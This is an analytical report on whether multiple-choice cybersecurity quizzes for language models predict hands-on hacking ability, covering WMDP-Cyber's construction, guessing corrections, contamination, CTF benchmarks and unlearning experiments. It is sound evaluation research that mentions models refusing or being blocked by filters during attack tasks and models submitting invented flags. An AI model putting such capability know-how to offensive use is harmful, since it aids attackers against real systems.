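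Interviews came closest to matching the hands-on tests. Examiners asked airmen to describe how they would do a task, without a manual but with the equipment at hand to point to. Interview scores correlated 0.73 on average with hands-on scores, ranging from 0.56 for jet engine mechanics to 0.88 for personnel specialists. That average covers all eight jobs, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 0.59 for multiple choice. Still, the result gives some reason to think that asking a model to explain an attack on a particular system would be more informative than asking it to pick from four options. It would also take more work, since someone has to grade the explanation.

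### Why knowledge and skill go together in people

People usually pick up facts and skills together, on the job. A mechanic who has replaced many fuel pumps can both do the work and answer questions about the order of the steps. The Air Force data fit this explanation. The number of times airmen had performed the tasks correlated 0.27 with their hands-on scores and 0.26 with their written scores. For length of service, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.27. These correlations are modest, so practice can't fully explain the scores. Scores on the military's general aptitude test, which was also a written test, correlated 0.30 with hands-on scores and 0.52 with written scores.

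A language model can acquire knowledge without practice. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text, which may include the full manual for a password-cracking program that the model has never run. Many developers then train it on practical tasks with tools, which is much closer to practice. Developers choose how much of this training to do, so two models with the same quiz score may have had very different amounts.

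People also can't read everything, so someone who knows what an obscure setting in a network scanner does has probably used the scanner. A written question about the setting is therefore an easy way to check experience. But a model may answer correctly only because the documentation was in its training data.

But reading seems to help a model more than it helps a person. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that models became reliable at the most common challenges in binary exploitation, which means attacking compiled programs. Macaulay and colleagues attribute this to the many published solutions to such challenges. Models were also unexpectedly good at attacking browsers, one of the hardest things human players do, which they attribute to the large amount of public research on browser security.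 These are observations by experienced competitors, who could not vary what the models had read. If they are right, a model can gain some hacking ability from reading about hacking, and its quiz scores might track its skill for a reason that hardly applies to people.

Schmidt and Hunter describe job-knowledge tests and work samples as methods for experienced workers, and the military project tested people already in the job. Even the weakest people tested had been trained and had done some of the work. It isn't clear that any of these correlations would hold for someone who had only read about the job, and a model with no practical training is closer to that situation. Evaluators need to measure the correlation in models instead of using a figure of 0.4 or 0.6 from human studies.

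### Security certifications and concept inventories

Professional security certifications use written or practical exams. The exam for the CISSP, a widely held certificate for experienced security staff, is mostly multiple-choice. The OSCP, a certificate in penetration testing (authorized hacking to find weaknesses), gives candidates about a day to break into machines on a practice network and another day to write a report.

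The CISSP is also some evidence of practical ability, because candidates normally need five years of relevant work experience as well as a pass in the exam. An employer who trusts the certificate is relying on both. For a model that passes the same exam, the exam result is the only evidence. Comparing how CISSP and OSCP holders perform at work wouldn't settle which exam is better, because people who choose the OSCP's day-long hacking exam probably already differ from those who choose the CISSP.

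Practical exams, like long practical tests of models, are limited because there is time for only a few machines. *Assessment of professional competence*, a review of research on medical exams, describes competence as "specific, not generic". A doctor who handles one case well may do badly on the next. Similarly, someone who can break into a web server may struggle with a Windows network.

Concept inventories are multiple-choice tests of a subject's central ideas, in which the wrong options reflect common student mistakes. The Cybersecurity Concept Inventory, for example, is for students taking a first course in the subject. A teacher can use the results to find out what a class has misunderstood. The same questions may reveal less about a language model, because the wrong options are based on students' misunderstandings and a model's may be different.

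### Capture-the-flag as a test of people

Capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions are closer to hacking than any written exam, and employers and national cyber teams recruit from them, but they don't cover the work of hacking evenly. Reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code, is a standard CTF category. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of people who attack systems for a living, found that it isn't representative of what they do.

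Team scores also don't measure each member's skill. *Battle Ground* (2023), an exploratory study of a university's CTF players, had two teams of four attack and defend systems for an hour. They finished with 3,950 and 3,146 points, but an employer couldn't use those totals to choose among the winning team's members.

Longer exercises give a fuller view of how skilled people work. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which security professionals spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network of about 40 machines. The researchers placed participants in an expert or an open division and expected the experts to progress faster toward their objectives.

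*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) used data from 33 of these people to study which techniques they chose. An automated system sorted network alerts into 11 categories of attack behavior, such as reconnaissance and lateral movement. The participants' division did not significantly predict their use of techniques (p = 0.584, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time). Scores on psychological scales, such as a test of reflective thinking, did predict which techniques they used.

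This result is limited evidence against the importance of expertise. The study measured how often people used each technique, and an expert and a less experienced attacker can both try lateral movement with very different success. All 33 participants were already skilled. In the statistical model, each psychological scale could affect each technique differently, but expertise could affect only the overall number of actions. The test could therefore have missed experts favoring different techniques if they took about as many actions in total. The result still suggests some caution about judging an attacker's or an AI model's skill from a list of the techniques used.

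AI has since made CTF results harder to interpret. Macaulay and colleagues, who run a university's competition program, say they asked the organizers of a beginners' event about their AI policy. The organizers replied that language models weren't much help and that no policy was needed. The researchers then built and ran an agent that solved 20 of the challenges in under ten minutes. At another competition, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. One of the three unsolved challenges required contestants to manipulate the organizers in person.

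A high rank in an open online competition may now reflect a player's skill, the model they used, or how much they could spend on it. One team reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI credits at a single event. A player told the researchers he had meant to learn cryptography but found the model could do it all. The study included only three interviews, so it can't show how common his experience is. Macaulay and colleagues extend their argument to practical exams, certification and hiring, where people also take results as evidence of ability. The concern seems strongest for work that candidates do at home, since an exam hall can still restrict their tools.

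Some organizers have started to check how players got their answers. RitzSec, an online competition, allowed limited use of AI but prohibited solving challenges entirely with AI. It banned about 100 teams after it closed. Its organizers asked teams in line for prizes to explain their solutions in writing and interviewed the top teams about the hardest challenges. They also identified teams that had submitted invented flags, a mistake that models make but people almost never do.

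## How multiple-choice cyber quizzes work and what moves the score

A multiple-choice quiz records only which letter the model picked, not how it reached that answer. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing how the questions were created and what besides knowledge of the subject could lead a model to the right letter.

### Writing the questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public set of questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Its security part, WMDP-Cyber, has 1,987 questions with four options each. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe how academics and technical consultants wrote the full set of 3,668 questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organizations checked each one. (The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the quiz, gave a total of 4,157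 questions, so the earliest published scores may refer to a slightly different test.)

The writers began with a threat model, an account of what an attacker would have to do. They divided a cyberattack into four stages and asked what an attacker might need to know at each. A fifth category covers background knowledge.

| Category | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 | 14% |
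| Reconnaissance | 20 | 1% |
| Weaponization and vulnerability discovery | 1,242 | 63% |
| Exploitation | 272 | 14% |
| Post-exploitation | 182 | 9% |

Weaponization means building an exploit for a weakness. Li and colleagues gave it the most questions because they consider it often the hardest part of an attack, and because one expert's exploit can spread to much less skilled attackers once someone adds it to a common hacking toolkit. Those reasons are sensible, but the uneven number of questions means the overall score mostly reflects weaponization. The 20 reconnaissance questions are too few to give a useful score of their own.

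One harmless question is about the purpose of the "-max_len" setting in LibFuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many varied inputs to find ones that crash it. The right answer is that the setting limits the length of a test input, and one wrong option is that it sets a maximum number of something. Defenders use LibFuzzer too, and someone who had never heard of it could probably guess the answer from the setting's name.

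About 880 of the other questions involve interpreting assembly code (the low-level instructions that a processor runs), program functions or network packets. A model can't answer those just by remembering a manual.

Li and colleagues wanted to publish the quiz without giving attackers instructions, so they chose questions about knowledge that comes before, is closely related to, or forms one component of the dangerous knowledge. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect machines, so they included separate questions about such components, favoring those with mainly offensive uses. The team removed questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked those questions but not the cyber ones.

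The quiz deliberately leaves out the most dangerous knowledge, so it is useful only if a model's scores on the safer questions track its knowledge of what was left out. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. A small model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after the researchers trained it to unlearn the subject. This gives the biology quiz some support, but it shows only that scores on one set of questions predict scores on another. Li and colleagues did not run a similar test for cyber.

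They also thought that a low score probably means a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but that a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model is unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps.

### Other security quizzes

Most other security quizzes were not designed to measure danger. CyberMetric and SecEval use questions that language models wrote from textbooks, standards and other technical documents, which is much cheaper than hiring experts. For example, *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a security-focused language model, includes one prompt that tells a model to write four-option questions with answers and explanations, and another that tells a model to check them against a list of requirements.

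Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) built *CyberCertBench* from professional certification questions that people share on public websites, and reviewed the answers by hand. Two of its four sets cover Cisco and Fortinet products, one covers general concepts in industrial security, and one covers a formal standard for industrial control systems. CTIBench tests threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods.

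The CyberMetric, SecEval and CTIBench scores in the table below come from *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026). They cover five general-purpose open-weight models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

| Quiz | Content | How offensive it is | Scores |
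|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful at each stage of an attack | Mostly, though defenders need much of it too | 89.8 to 91.1% for the five models in Meta's table |
| CyberMetric-2000 | General professional security knowledge | Little | 87.4 to 92.6% |
| SecEval | Nine areas of security, including how to apply protective controls | Little | 56.2 to 68.0% |
| CTIBench (multiple-choice part) | Attack patterns, attackers, detection and mitigation | Describes attacks, but for defenders | 61.9 to 69.4% |
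| CyberCertBench | Networking, security products and industrial security | Almost none | Best score 62.4% on the Fortinet product set and 81% on the industrial standard |

A model could do well on the last four by knowing how to run a secure network. Levi and colleagues at IBM trained models on security material chosen for defensive work, and one model's CTIBench score rose from 63.1 to 75.2 percent. The model had mostly studied how to detect and investigate attacks, but an evaluator who treated the score as a measure of offensive ability would conclude that it had become more dangerous. Some of that knowledge would help an attacker, but the score doesn't measure how much.

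### From answers to a percentage

Li and colleagues gave open-weight models each question with its four options and counted as the answer whichever letter (A, B, C or D) the model assigned the highest probability as the next piece of text. Other evaluators let the model reason in writing before answering, and Levi and colleagues found that this improved results on complex security quizzes. GPT-4 scored 55.3 percent on WMDP-Cyber in 2024, and the best model in Meta's table scored 91.1 percent. Most of that rise is probably real, but a change in procedure could account for part of it.

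A model that knows nothing can expect 25 percent on four-option questions. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected score is k + (1 − k) × 0.25, and solving for k gives:

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing on four-option questions turns a score of 70 percent into (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60 percent. The same correction turns GPT-4's 55.3 percent into 40 percent and Meta's 91.1 percent into 88 percent. It never changes the order of models that took the same quiz, but it shows that a raw score of 40 percent, which becomes 20 percent, represents much less knowledge than it seems to.

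The assumption behind the correction is crude because it ignores partial knowledge. Suppose a model knows 40 percent of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on every other question. It will guess half of those correctly on average, so its score will also be 70 percent (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50). The corrected score would be 60 percent, even though the model knows only 40 percent of the answers.

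The correction also depends on the format. In CyberCertBench, some questions have more than one right option, and a model gets credit only if it picks all of them and nothing else. A random guess at two options out of four is right one time in six. A 70 percent score under that rule takes more knowledge than 70 percent on WMDP-Cyber.

The number of questions determines how much a score could vary by chance. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for a score p on n questions is:

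p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 70 percent on 1,987 questions has a 95 percent margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,987), or about two points either way. At 91 percent, the margin is about 1.3 points. The five models in Meta's table differ by at most 1.3 points, or roughly 26 questions, so their order may be due to chance.

Small quizzes have much larger margins of error. CyberCertBench's set on the industrial standard has 53 questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 percent on it, with a margin of about 11 points. Keppler and colleagues note that no other model passed their 80 percent mark. They call that mark a human expert baseline, but it is a typical pass mark for professional certificates, and they didn't give the questions to any human experts.

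These margins show only how much the score might vary with a different sample of similar questions, not whether the quiz measures the right thing. They are also calculated as if the questions were independent, so they are too narrow when a quiz contains duplicates. Researchers have found duplicates in WMDP.

### Answering without the question

One way to check a quiz is to give a model only the four options, without the question. If it still scores well above 25 percent, something other than the question is leading it to the right answer.

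In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three models only the answer options from the biology part of WMDP, without the questions. The best model chose the right answer about 55 percent of the time. Always picking the longest option, which requires no knowledge, scored 46 percent. They then discarded the questions that the models could guess from the options alone, leaving 868 of 1,273.

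A model that knew 44 percent of the answers on such a quiz would score 58 percent if it guessed the rest at random, but could score 70 percent if it picked the longest option instead.

There is much less evidence for the cyber part. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment that tried to make a model forget facts tested by WMDP, then trained it further to see whether its accuracy recovered. The right answer was the longest option in 52 percent of the 21 cyber questions where accuracy recovered, but in only one of the 7 others. The LibFuzzer question was one of the two with the strongest recovery, perhaps because its wording gives the answer away. But 28 questions are far too few to estimate how much of WMDP-Cyber a model could guess, and picking the longest option may work less well on questions about code.

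It isn't always a problem when a model answers correctly without seeing the question. In one example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question correctly. To tell these apart, *BenchMarker* has models guess the missing question and uses another model to judge whether the guess matches the original.

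*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports both kinds of behavior in models that reason before answering. It also reports that these models do even better than earlier ones when they see only the options. In one case, the right option differed in content from the other three, and the models could no longer pick it out after the researchers made the options more alike.

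Options can also help when the question is visible. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared models that saw the options while they reasoned with models that saw them only after working on the question. It found a widespread advantage from seeing the options during reasoning, even after subtracting what the models could get from the options alone. A person can do the same on a math exam by working backward from the answers. Some points on a security quiz therefore reflect skill at comparing four suggested answers, and a real attack doesn't provide any.

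### Contamination, option order and refusals

A quiz is contaminated if a model saw its questions and answers in training. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so any model trained on web text from after that date could have seen it. CyberCertBench's questions were on public websites before Keppler and colleagues collected them, so models could have seen them there even though Keppler and colleagues declined to republish the text.

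The quiz is meant to measure whether a model knows facts such as what LibFuzzer's "-max_len" setting does. A model can get the same score by learning those facts from the documentation or by memorizing the quiz, but a model that memorized the quiz might fail a question about a neighboring setting.

Testing a model on unpublished questions is the best way to tell whether it has memorized answers. The 122 withheld biology questions could be used for this, but WMDP-Cyber has no comparable private set. O'Brien and colleagues used a weaker check in their options-only test. One of their three models, Llama 3.3, has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP came out, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for its success. That reasoning doesn't apply to the models in Meta's table, which are all much newer than the quiz. Their 90 percent scores could include some memorized answers,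 and there is no way to estimate how many from the scores alone.

Option order can affect the score because some models favor a particular letter when they are uncertain. If a model tends to choose A, and A is the right answer to more than a quarter of the questions, this bias inflates its score. Comparing the probabilities of the four letters, as Li and colleagues did, makes a quiz especially vulnerable to the bias. Testers can correct for it by asking each question several times with the options shuffled and counting it as correct only if the model chooses the correct answer every time. The test is still short when run four times.

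Refusals can lower scores. When an evaluator reads the answer from letter probabilities, a model can't refuse, because one of the four letters always has the highest probability. When the model writes its answer, the evaluator has to decide how to score a refusal. Suppose a model would get 90 percent of the questions right but refuses one in ten at random. Counting refusals as errors gives 81 percent, while leaving those questions out gives 90. Two developers with identical models could therefore publish scores nine points apart. The effect on WMDP-Cyber is probably smaller for most models, since it excludes the questions that experts thought most sensitive.

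### Saturation

A quiz is saturated when the best models all score near the top. Keppler and colleagues found that leading models had perfect or nearly perfect scores on an 80-question version of CyberMetric. On the 2,000-question version, Levi and colleagues measured 87.4 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters and 92.6 percent for one with 120 billion. The larger model is better at many things, but its score on this quiz is only 5.2 points higher.

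Mistakes in a saturated quiz may also keep the top score below 100 percent. If 5 percent of the quiz's listed answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 95 percent. As scores rise above 90 percent, a growing share of the remaining "errors" could be mistakes in the quiz.

Keppler and colleagues tried to restore some difficulty by removing every question that at least two of three small models had answered correctly. This removed about half of the certification questions. The best models lost only a little accuracy on the harder version, while one of the small models, Ministral 3B, fell from 62 to 18 percent. Part of that drop results from the method, because Ministral's correct answers were used to choose which questions to remove. Qwen2.5 7B's 25-point drop is stronger evidence, because that model was not used in the selection.

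Harder questions don't necessarily make a quiz more relevant to attacks. In CyberCertBench, models scored lowest on the set about configuring Fortinet's products. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 53 questions about the industrial standard, but that is weak evidence that the newer model is worse at hacking.

### Quizzes as a screen

Most of the practical case for quizzes holds despite these problems. When Li and colleagues wrote WMDP, many tests of dangerous abilities were private, needed a lot of manual work and covered only a few ways to cause harm. A model could fail all of them and still be useful to an attacker in other ways. A quiz can cover hundreds of topics in one run, and anyone can repeat it with the same questions. It is also safe, because it runs no exploits and puts no network at risk.

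Multiple-choice quizzes work on models that can't take other tests. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only to predict text, so the models could answer multiple-choice questions but could not have acted as agents or held much of a conversation. Quizzes also take little enough compute to repeat many times while a model is in training. This convenience matters to developers because many of their cyber thresholds rest only on capability benchmarks or narrow attack scenarios, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

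An agent with a search engine can quickly look up what "-max_len" does, which weakens the most important claim, that a low score rules a model out as a source of serious help.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a version of this problem in biology. They trained models from scratch on data with text about biological threats removed. On the WMDP biology quiz without its easily guessed questions, the most strictly filtered model scored 35 percent, compared with 43 percent for a model trained on all the data. When the researchers scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare options, the filtered model fell to 24 percent, about what random guessing would give.

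They then wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, so they could use dangerous information that they had never learned.

This test was easier than a real search because someone had already found the right passage, and a model that knows nothing about a subject may not know what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the facts directly, so the model might add little. That argument works for a chatbot that passes on what it finds, but less well for an agent that can read the documentation and then run the commands, because the person may have been able to find the manual but not use it.

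A low score may also be easy to reverse. Li and colleagues developed a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and it reduced Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Cyber from 44.0 to 28.2 percent. But when they applied the method to a closely related model and then trained that model on text about hacking, its score recovered. The extra training may have uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. Either way, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it the same way.

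The questions about code are a better screen for agents than the factual ones because no website explains what an unfamiliar function does, though an agent could still run the function and observe the result. Evaluators could account for much of the effect of tools by giving the quiz twice, once from memory and once with search and ordinary software tools. A model that still scored close to 25 percent with the tools would be much more likely to be safe than one that had only failed from memory.

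## Whether quiz scores track hands-on performance

The obvious way to check a security quiz is to give the same models hands-on hacking tasks and compare the results. Several companies and research groups have published results of this kind, though few set out to test the quiz.

### Amazon's Nova Premier

In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) compared Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, with the earlier Nova Pro. Nova Premier did clearly better on a pooled set of public security quizzes but no better on 40 public CTF challenges. They took this to mean that the model's greater knowledge had not made it better at carrying out attacks.

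They also describe six of Nova Premier's attempts at challenges from Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF tasks from past competitions. The model solved one by recognizing that a program was in a common compressed format, unpacking it, running it and reading off the flag. In the other five, it named a suitable technique but didn't finish. For example, it was given part of a private encryption key and planned how to rebuild the rest, but never did the arithmetic. In another, it spotted a memory error and knew what type of exploit would work, but didn't write one.

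Lack of skill may not fully explain why the model seems to know a lot about hacking but did poorly on the hands-on tasks. One of the five attempts failed because Amazon's content filters blocked the model before it could write the attack code. Krishna and colleagues suspect that safety training also contributed to several other failures, including those on the encryption puzzles. If they are right, the flat CTF score reflects safety measures as well as skill, which weakens their conclusion about knowledge and ability.

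Elicitation was probably weak too. Amazon counted only challenges that the model solved "in a single response". In the traces, the model runs several commands in a row, so the phrase may mean one attempt instead of one message, but an attacker could try again. Macaulay and colleagues, reviewing the main CTF benchmarks, found that putting a model inside agent software made more difference than moving to the next model generation. A basic set-up could therefore hide a real difference between Nova Pro and Nova Premier.

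The test also had only 40 challenges, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement by chance. If each model had solved 8 of them, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 17.5 percentage points, or somewhat less because both models faced the same challenges.

The biology results in the same report show nearly the opposite pattern. Nova Premier beat Nova Pro by 2 points on the biology questions in WMDP, but by 14 points on questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures. Both are written tests, so they don't measure laboratory skill, but they show that a small gain on a knowledge quiz can accompany a large gain on more practical questions.

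### Four models and three hands-on tests

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives quiz scores and hands-on results for four open-weight models, including Meta's own Code World Model (CWM).

| Model | WMDP-Cyber quiz | Cybench challenges solved (of 40) | Hack The Box steps completed | Private exploit challenges solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% | 1 |
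| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% | 2 |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% | 2 |

Each model had ten 15-minute attempts at every hands-on challenge. For Cybench and the private challenges, the score is pass@10, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. No model took over any of the ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a hacking training platform, so the useful figure there is the average share of steps completed.

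Of the four models, the one with the best quiz score did worst on Cybench, and the one with the worst quiz score did best. The correlation between quiz and Cybench scores is −0.79, while the correlation between quiz scores and performance on the Hack The Box steps is 0.96. Someone who had run only one of these hands-on tests might have concluded that quizzes are useless or excellent, depending on which test they ran.

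Four models are too few to support either conclusion. In agent safety, for example, two tests seemed to rank a small group of models in opposite orders, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that this pattern disappeared in a group of 18.

The design of the Hack The Box test may explain part of its agreement with the quiz. Meta told the models which types of vulnerability were present and what steps to take. When a model failed a step, it received the correct result and moved on to the next. No model had to complete a whole attack by itself, so the test was closer to a series of separate practical questions.

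Refusals also complicate these results. gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on how to solve a challenge instead of attacking, which Meta calls a possible "soft refusal". The model still came first on Cybench, so quiz scores would probably have predicted Cybench results even less well without those refusals.

In a caveat about construct validity, Meta's report calls the hands-on tests "useful proxies" that under-represent long attacks, cloud systems and deception. Even if a quiz predicted Cybench scores perfectly, it would be weak evidence of a model's ability in those areas.

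### Why the percentages cannot be subtracted

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, report about 70 percent success on security knowledge and 20 to 40 percent in multi-step attack-and-defense contests, which they describe as a pronounced gap between knowledge and capability. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that models lose 30 to 50 points when they have to act, because the two figures measure success on different tasks.

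But the 20 to 40 percent is the share of matches won. In each 20-minute match, two AI teams attacked each other's systems while protecting their own. Alias1, a model made by the researchers' company, won two of ten matches against GPT-5, lost four and tied four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won three, lost two and tied five. Only one team can win a match, so the two teams' average win rate can't exceed 50 percent however skilled they are, and two flawless teams might tie every match and both score zero.

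Subtracting one ordinary score from another doesn't work much better, because the gap depends mostly on how hard the designers made each test. Alias1 got 72 percent on the SecEval quiz and solved 67 percent of some basic CTF challenges, a gap of 5 points. It also got 89 percent on the CyberMetric quiz and solved 22 percent of some robot-hacking challenges, a gap of 67 points.

The scales differ in other ways:

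- Blind guessing earns about 25 percent on a four-option quiz and close to nothing on a CTF task.
- A model that has a 10 percent chance of solving a task in one attempt has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the attempts are independent.
- A model that completes nine of the ten steps in a CTF task usually gets no credit.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares GPT-4o's 87.8 percent on a quiz with its 19.5 percent on CTF tasks. GPT-4o may well have known more than it could use, but we can't tell how much more from those two scores.

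Even two scores on the same quiz may not be comparable, because they may cover different questions. SecBench reportedly has 47,910 questions, but *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) could use only 661. SecBench's developers had released just 3,000, and most of the multiple-choice ones weren't in English.

It is safer to compare how two tests separate the same models. Four models in CAIBench have both CyberMetric and Cybench scores. They all score between 87 and 89 percent on CyberMetric but range from 10 to 31 percent on Cybench. Alias0, a less advanced version of alias1, scored higher than alias1 on SecEval (78 percent against 72) but solved fewer of the Cybench challenges (14 percent against 31). This comparison supports Sanz-Gómez and colleagues better than their headline figures do, although the team was testing its own company's models and gave each model only one attempt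 per challenge.

### The same facts without the options

Another approach is to keep the subject matter the same and change only the task. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,996 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 generated from competitors' write-ups of how they solved challenges. It also uses a second version of each question without the options.

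One question concerns a server that reports only whether a command succeeded or failed. The model has to find out whether a folder contains files starting with "f". Picking the right command from four options is much easier than coming up with it.

| | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| Five undergraduate CTF players (sample of questions) | 63.3% | 32.7% |

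GPT-4o and Llama 3 were about one point apart on the quiz and 14 points apart without the answer options. Strict marking may explain some of the drop in scores, since an answer counted only if it would work without any changes. But the same marking applied to both models, so it doesn't easily explain why one model's score fell so much further.

An agent can identify the right technique and still fail to carry it out. Ji and colleagues read the logs of earlier CTF experiments and found agents that couldn't install a software library or fix errors in their own scripts. One agent correctly saw that it had to factor a large number, then tried slow methods until it ran out of time instead of looking up the answer in an online database. These failures don't look like refusals, so they are better evidence of a gap between knowing and doing than the Nova Premier traces. But they come from much older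 models, and current agents handle this type of problem far better.

### Newer models are better at everything

A correlation between quiz scores and CTF scores would be less likely to be due to chance if it covered enough models. It could still mislead, because developers tend to improve many abilities at once. The table below uses invented data for nine models, three at each level of general ability, as measured by tests unrelated to security.

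| General ability score | Quiz scores of the three models | CTF scores of the same models, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46, 50, 54 | 10, 16, 10 |
| 60 | 66, 70, 74 | 34, 28, 34 |
| 80 | 86, 90, 94 | 50, 56, 50 |

Across all nine models, quiz and CTF scores have a correlation of 0.97. Within any row, the correlation is zero, and the models with the lowest and highest quiz scores in that row solve the same share of CTF tasks. Once we know a model's general ability, its quiz score doesn't help us predict its CTF score.

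A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores go together after accounting for a third. With q for the quiz, c for CTF tasks and g for general ability, the formula is:

r(qc, given g) = (r(qc) − r(qg) × r(cg)) / √((1 − r(qg)²) × (1 − r(cg)²))

In the invented table, general ability correlates 0.981 with quiz scores and 0.985 with CTF scores. The product of these, 0.966, equals the correlation between quiz and CTF scores before rounding, so the top of the fraction is zero.

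Quiz and hands-on scores may correlate largely because both track general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a correlation of 0.86 between WMDP-Cyber accuracy and a general capability score based on other benchmarks. (It reports the figure as negative because it counts a low WMDP score as a good result.) If a CTF test correlated 0.85 with general ability, quiz and CTF scores would correlate at about 0.73 through general ability alone. An observed correlation of 0.80 would look strong, but the partial correlation, controlling for general ability, would be only about 0.26.

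Other work points to a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put the share at 79.4 percent in a different set of scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one exception, a profile common among Claude models that combines strong coding with weaker vision and math.

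None of the comparisons between quizzes and CTF tasks described above controls for general ability. This may not matter if we only want a rough forecast from the quiz. If general ability raises both scores, a model with a higher quiz score is probably better at hacking. But the forecast could fail for models whose developer treats cyber skills differently from other skills.

Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities in particular during training, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the later Opus 5 improved broadly but lagged on offensive cyber tasks, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. A quiz that mostly tracks general ability would probably make such models look more dangerous than they are.

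### Changing what a model knows

An experiment on one model avoids much of this confounding. Researchers can add or remove security knowledge, leave everything else unchanged, and test whether the model gets better or worse at hacking.

Ji and colleagues did the first half of this. They built an agent that could retrieve short notes extracted from CTF write-ups, gave it better tools, and tested GPT-4 Turbo on 100 challenges with and without each addition.

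| Set-up | Found the weakness | Solved the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier basic agent | 48 | 39 |
| Better tools only | 76 | 59 |
| Retrieved notes only | 69 | 61 |
| Better tools and retrieved notes | 82 | 73 |

With the better tools, the notes raised the number of solved challenges from 59 to 73. The underlying model was the same, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gain. The notes seem to have helped most after the agent had found the weakness. It found the weakness but failed to solve the challenge in 17 cases without the notes and in 9 with them.

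GPT-4 Turbo scored 86 percent on the multiple-choice quiz made from these notes, but it still benefited from being given the relevant note at the right moment. High quiz scores may therefore not show whether a model recalls the right fact when it isn't listed as an option, which matters in practice.

This evidence is still limited. Ji and colleagues ran each challenge once per set-up, and the notes included example attack commands, which are more like instructions than facts. Some notes may also have described challenges very similar to the test challenges.

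Removing a model's cyber knowledge would more directly test whether a low quiz score means low ability. Li and colleagues tried one removal method on Zephyr-7B, and *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes another that lowered the same model's WMDP-Cyber score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge quiz, fell by less than one point. The test would also require giving the model CTF tasks before and after the removal, but Zephyr-7B would probably solve almost none of them either way.

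Another unlearning study, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), also measured its success with multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Cyber. The researchers judged that 20 of the 128 questions they reviewed didn't test dangerous knowledge, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. They calculated that a model which had lost only the dangerous knowledge should still score about 30 percent. Agents constantly need basic commands like that one, so a method that also erased them could ruin an agent's CTF score, and the drop wouldn't show that the dangerous facts had mattered.

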